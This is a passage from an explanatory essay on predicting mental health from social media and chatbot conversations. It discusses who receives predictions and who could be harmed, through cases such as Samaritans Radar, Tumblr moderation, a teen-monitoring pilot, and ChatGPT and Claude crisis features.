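Labels had not improved much by the end of 2021. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, which covers papers up to then, found that only 16 of 119 datasets had direct information about whether users had a disorder. In 57% of the datasets, the labels were based on neither such information nor input from clinicians. Many of those papers predate the 2020 list, so these figures are not a fair test of the list's influence. But *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) still describes researchers inferring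 a diagnosis from forum membership or a statement like "I have depression". It adds that some write a single question of their own when they could use an established questionnaire.

The 2020 list also doesn't specify which performance measures to report, so a paper could satisfy all 12 items with an accuracy figure from a sample in which half the people were ill. Reporting sensitivity and specificity would take no extra work, and a clinic could use them to estimate the number of false positives among its own patients before adopting the model.

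## Deciding who acts on a prediction and who could be harmed

A correct prediction can still do harm if the wrong person sees it or if the person meant to act on it responds badly, and more testing cannot fix that. Before anyone uses mental health inference on real people, they have to decide whom to tell when someone is flagged, who has to respond, what help to offer, and who must never see the result.

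### Telling a person's followers

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched Samaritans Radar, a free plug-in to alert Twitter users when people they followed seemed to be in distress. The charity knew of people who had tweeted about suicide, received no reply and then taken their own lives, according to Responsible Data's case study of the project, *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016).

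Radar searched the tweets of every account a subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and guidance on offering support. Nobody notified the person who wrote the tweet. Within a week, more than 4,000 people had activated Radar, according to Bend Bulletin's *Using social media to spot distress proves risky* (2015). Together they followed nearly 1.9 million accounts.

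Samaritans designed Radar after a 2013 study found that rates of tweets from users judged to be at risk were associated with suicide rates. A link between rates might help a health service decide where to send staff, but it doesn't show that a particular person who tweets "hate myself" is in danger.

The charity argued that Radar revealed nothing new, because subscribers could already see the tweets. But Responsible Data points out that tweets were easy to miss. Someone with few followers who posted at 3 a.m. could reasonably expect almost nobody to notice, but Radar put the post in an inbox, where a subscriber could still find it in the morning.

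Many of the critics came from the mental health community on Twitter. They feared that people would censor themselves and lose a place where they found support. They also saw that Radar would alert stalkers and bullies, as well as friends, when someone was struggling. Northwestern Engineering's *Using AI to Identify Mental Health Issues on Social Media*, a report on a talk by Chancellor, says that people did use Radar for bullying. It gives no example, and the charity's own account mentions only the potential for it.

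Samaritans let people opt out of Radar, but as with opting out of a research study, this only helped people who knew they were being monitored. The charity suspended it after nine days, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015. Its chief executive cited concerns about data protection and privacy, according to Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently*.

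De Choudhury said in a Bend Bulletin article that the Radar episode was no reason to stop research on timely interventions, but that researchers needed to consider who should be able to use such tools and where to set limits on technology that judges individuals. Her comments, made four years before the taxonomy, are a fair diagnosis of what went wrong. Radar gave access to anyone who followed an account, and anyone on Twitter can follow a public account.

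### Who has to respond

Tumblr's moderators were a more obvious choice to receive predictions, since they already judged posts as part of their job. The site bans posts that promote eating disorders but lets people discuss having one. As an intern there, Chancellor worked on a classifier to help moderators tell these posts apart, which she describes in Radical AI's 2021 podcast interview *Predicting Mental Illness Through AI with Stevie Chancellor*. The team didn't want the software to make close calls by itself, so the classifier sorted posts into low, medium and high risk of breaking the rules. Moderators would see the medium and high groups and decide what to remove.

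Chancellor, Kalantidis and colleagues (2017) probably describe the same system in *Multimodal Classification of Moderated Online Pro-Eating Disorder Content*. They collected about 877,000 public photo posts with tags linked to eating disorders, had experts rate a sample, and trained a neural network on the images and tags. In the final test, the network caught 85% of the posts that broke the rules, but only 52% of the posts it flagged had broken them.

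One of its false positives was a black and white photo of a slim person who appeared to be a healthy weight. It also missed a photo with the words "starve on" across it, because it couldn't read text inside images. Current models can read such text, so they would be less likely to make that mistake.

The team never put the classifier into use because it would have burdened moderators. Chancellor says they were already overwhelmed, and the classifier would have given them a huge number of extra posts to review, many of them graphic and upsetting. If the 2017 figures applied, almost half of those posts would have been false alarms. A stricter threshold would have flagged fewer posts but missed more dangerous ones. Automatic removal would have spared the moderators, but it would also have deleted posts from people who were looking for support.

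Removing posts can also cause harm even when they were correctly identified. Chancellor and colleagues cite evidence that after Instagram banned certain tags, the community that used them became more insular and focused on more dangerous ideas. But they also cite research suggesting that such posts encourage other users to harm themselves. A moderator therefore has to weigh the risk to the person who wrote the post against the risk to everyone who might read it.

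It is even less clear who has a duty to help the person. Chancellor told Radical AI that the doctors she works with have an ethical duty to intervene when a patient in front of them seems to be at risk, but don't know how to apply that duty to social media data. She said she had no idea whether platforms have the same duty.

She had faced a version of the problem as a volunteer moderator of an online women's community. One member, who was clearly struggling with disordered eating, insisted the community was her safe place to talk about it. The moderators couldn't give her medical support and worried about the effect on other members, so they banned her temporarily. They told her she was welcome back when she was in a better state, but she never returned.

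De Choudhury lists the legal and ethical "duty to rescue" among the unresolved issues if clinicians start to share decisions with software. Suppose a hospital's system flags a patient on Saturday night and nobody reads the alert until Monday. The hospital has then failed to act on a warning it could not have had without the system. That is a good reason not to switch on such a system until somebody has agreed to read its alerts at all hours.

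### What help to offer

The easiest response is an automatic message suggesting a suicide hotline. Chancellor says other researchers have found that people see these prompts as patronising and poorly matched to their needs. She recommends hotlines for people who want privacy and anonymity, but objects to giving everyone the same response. Someone who is suicidal after losing a job needs different help from someone who has lived with depression for years.

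De Choudhury adds that bad experiences with either therapy or helplines put people off the other. A prompt may therefore point someone to a kind of service that has already failed them.

Still, only the flagged person sees a prompt, and they can ignore it. This is a considerable advantage when most flags are wrong, as they will be for any rare condition. Being shown a hotline number unnecessarily is annoying, but a needless police visit can be frightening and may reveal the prediction to family or neighbours.

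Facebook went much further than prompts. In 2017 it introduced an algorithm to detect users who might harm themselves, and the next year its head of safety said the algorithm led the company to contact emergency responders for about ten users a day, according to Northwestern Engineering. Some of those calls may have saved lives. But Chancellor doubts that most users know about the monitoring, and she expects that people who find out will change what they post or talk elsewhere. She says online communities, including some she studies as high-risk, save lives. If monitoring drives people out of them, the harm will be hard to measure because there will be no data from people who stop posting.

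According to Chancellor, the best interventions come from friends and family. Radar relied on the same idea but treated every follower as a friend. Even someone close can cause harm. Prothro (2025), in an article on social media and suicide, cites the case of Conrad Roy III, who died by suicide in 2014 after his girlfriend encouraged him to do it. Software can't reliably tell which relationships are safe, so it makes sense to let people choose a contact in advance.

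### Who must never see the result

Allen Frances, a psychiatrist at Duke University, warned in the Bend Bulletin article that insurers and employers might secretly use untested diagnostic apps if the public got used to running them on one another. He imagined consultants vetting job applicants' mental health from their Twitter accounts. He expected crude algorithms to mislabel millions of people by mistaking expressions of distress for clinical depression.

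Better accuracy would not make it acceptable for employers or insurers to use these predictions. An employer who correctly inferred that an applicant had schizophrenia could reject them without giving a reason, and the applicant would never know there was a prediction to challenge. An insurer might say it would use the result to offer early treatment, but it could also use it to charge more.

Stigma also makes disclosure dangerous when nobody intends harm. In *Who is the "Human" in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Chancellor and colleagues cite research linking stigma to delayed or refused treatment, less support from other people and lower self-esteem. A prediction meant to bring someone into care early could have the opposite effect if coworkers or relatives found out.

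Chancellor tries to prevent misuse by not releasing her datasets. She told Radical AI that this harms science, because other researchers can't compare their models with hers, but she thinks it is the best trade-off when she can't predict how the data might affect people. Withholding the data conflicts with the taxonomy's call for reproducible research. Publishing the methods in full while keeping the posts private would partly resolve the conflict, though outsiders would still have to trust the reported results.

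### How researchers describe the people they study

*Who is the "Human"* looks for an earlier source of harm in how researchers write. Chancellor and colleagues collected 55 papers, published up to 2017, on predicting individuals' mental health from social media. Chancellor read them all and marked the words used for the people involved. The team found 164 different terms and grouped them into the five descriptions listed earlier, which range from patient to data point.

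Of the 55 papers, 46 used at least four of the five ways of describing people. Many described individuals who suffer and need help in their introductions, then called them "samples" or "positives" in the technical sections and wrote of "harvesting" their data. Seventeen papers used the word "patient", although none had recruited people through a clinic or confirmed that they were in treatment. Some called the comparison group "normal", which implies that the people in the other group are abnormal.

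Saying that a model was tested on "patients" can mislead a hospital into expecting it to work on the hospital's own patients. The schizophrenia study described earlier found that models trained on Twitter users' self-reports did badly on people with a clinical diagnosis.

The larger worry is dehumanization, which here means seeing people as abstract and distant from oneself and explaining their behaviour as caused rather than intended. Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury argue that this distance could make it easier to justify exposing private information or releasing data gathered unethically. They don't accuse anyone of deliberately dehumanizing people, and two of them had papers in the sample.

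De Choudhury and Chancellor have good evidence about the language papers use, but much weaker evidence that it leads to mistreatment. They analysed published papers and did not ask the researchers how they made decisions, or the people described how they felt about the language. They noticed that papers with more consistent language also paid more attention to ethics and privacy. Careful teams may do both, in which case correcting a team's vocabulary would not make it more careful. The study rejects a list of approved words for much the same reason.

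### Whether participation can work

Their main remedy is participatory design, which the taxonomy also called for. The Radar case supports it. Samaritans had consulted university researchers, who supplied examples of suicidal phrases, but the objections that ended the project came from Twitter users with mental health problems, who identified the danger from stalkers within days. In its apology, Samaritans said it had to consult "even more widely", and it then spent six months asking people what they wanted from online support.

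*Who is the "Human"* also raises a serious objection to this remedy. Machine learning has to turn people into rows of numbers and looks for patterns that hold across many of them, but participation depends on what is particular to each person, including the context that the numbers leave out. The paper calls machine learning's treatment of people as objects of study fundamentally at odds with human-centred design, which treats them as subjects with a say in the outcome. It adds that too much attention from researchers can itself burden a community.

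One response is to make the models more personal. De Choudhury reports that when her team grouped people with similar lifestyles and built a model for each group, predictions improved by 4% to 78% over a general approach. But the grouping required data from physical sensors. Chancellor says modeling one person's experience with current methods would take hundreds of posts. More personal models require more surveillance, which participants may not want.

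Participants can shape a project without changing the mathematics, because many of the important decisions come before or after it. They can help decide what to predict, who sees the result and whether to build anything. In 2021 Chancellor was working on a project with a doctor, computing researchers and people who had experienced the illness being studied. They began by asking what the problem was. Most computer science research, including her own, had assumed that the goal was to spot high-risk behaviour immediately. The group wanted to find out when people would welcome help and what form it should take.

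Participation has since changed at least one of Chancellor's designs. Her research has involved more than 150 people, according to the University of Minnesota's *Making the internet a safer place with Stevie Chancellor*. One participant suggested that recommendation systems should work like a choose-your-own-adventure story, with users making choices after viewing a set of content. The team hadn't thought of this, and it became central to the design. That system recommended content, however, and researchers would face a harder test if participants told them to abandon a prediction project. *Who is the "Human"* accepts that participation may lead researchers to abandon a project.

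### A monitoring tool for teenagers

De Choudhury is now involved in a project that could send alerts to parents and the police. Children's Healthcare of Atlanta and Georgia Tech are testing a tool from her lab that monitors teenagers' social media for signs of declining mental health, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *Children's and GT Test Teen Mental Health Social Media Tool* (2026). The researchers plan to recruit 200 outpatients aged 13 to 17 who have been to the hospital's emergency departments with severe mental health problems. Participants will donate their past social media data, and the team will check whether the tool's predictions match the timing of their emergency visits.

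If the predictions are accurate enough, the tool will monitor activity in real time and send three levels of alert:

- **To the teenager:** a message suggesting a break from social media or a different way of looking at what happened there.
- **To the parents:** a message when the tool detects behaviour that calls for a caregiver to step in.
- **To 911:** a call for emergency help when it detects an imminent risk to the teenager or someone in their social network.

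This plan addresses more of the questions in the taxonomy than Radar did. The teenagers opt in, and the work falls under the US rules on human subjects because the researchers recruit patients and use their medical records. Emergency visits are much better evidence of illness than a phrase in a tweet, and the team will test the tool on past data before using it to send alerts.

An alert may go to a parent who is causing the teenager's distress, or reveal something the teenager wasn't ready to tell a parent. The tool could also call the police because of a risk to someone in the teenager's network, even though the people in that network have not opted in. A test on 200 teenagers who have all had a serious crisis will provide little evidence about false alarms among teenagers who haven't, which would matter if the hospital offered the tool more widely.

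### Chatbots that estimate distress

Chatbot companies make similar inferences from private conversations, on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for a typical week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
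| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. These percentages are tiny, but NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimated from them that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. NPR was still using the 2025 figures in September 2026.

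On validity, OpenAI says that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases, but it doesn't report how many false positives it produces. If the system wrongly flagged only one unaffected user in 500 for suicidal intent, its false positives would outnumber its correct flags.

OpenAI did involve stakeholders, though mainly experts. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. When they judged whether a response was desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If specialists disagree this often about what to say to someone in distress, it is worth asking people who have been in distress themselves.

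*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the "safety summaries" that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2026. These are short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. They could help it recognise a dangerous request that looks harmless by itself. But they also record a person's possible suicidal thoughts, and they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own tests, so some contain mistakes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, which reduces the risk of misuse but does not remove it.

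The same month, OpenAI introduced an optional alert that avoids most of Radar's mistakes. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, a user can name one adult, who has to accept the role. If the monitoring system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case before any alert goes out. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour and limits what the message to the contact includes.

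So the user knows about the monitoring, chooses who will be told, and gets a warning first. But the feature protects only people who have someone they trust and set it up in advance. NPR reports that setting it up may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

Anthropic has chosen a milder response for its chatbot, Claude. A classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and shows the user a banner with ways to reach human support, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*. It also flags fiction about suicide, so a novelist may see the banner while working on a chapter. That is a minor inconvenience, but Chancellor says people find this kind of automatic prompt patronising, and someone in real danger can easily dismiss it.
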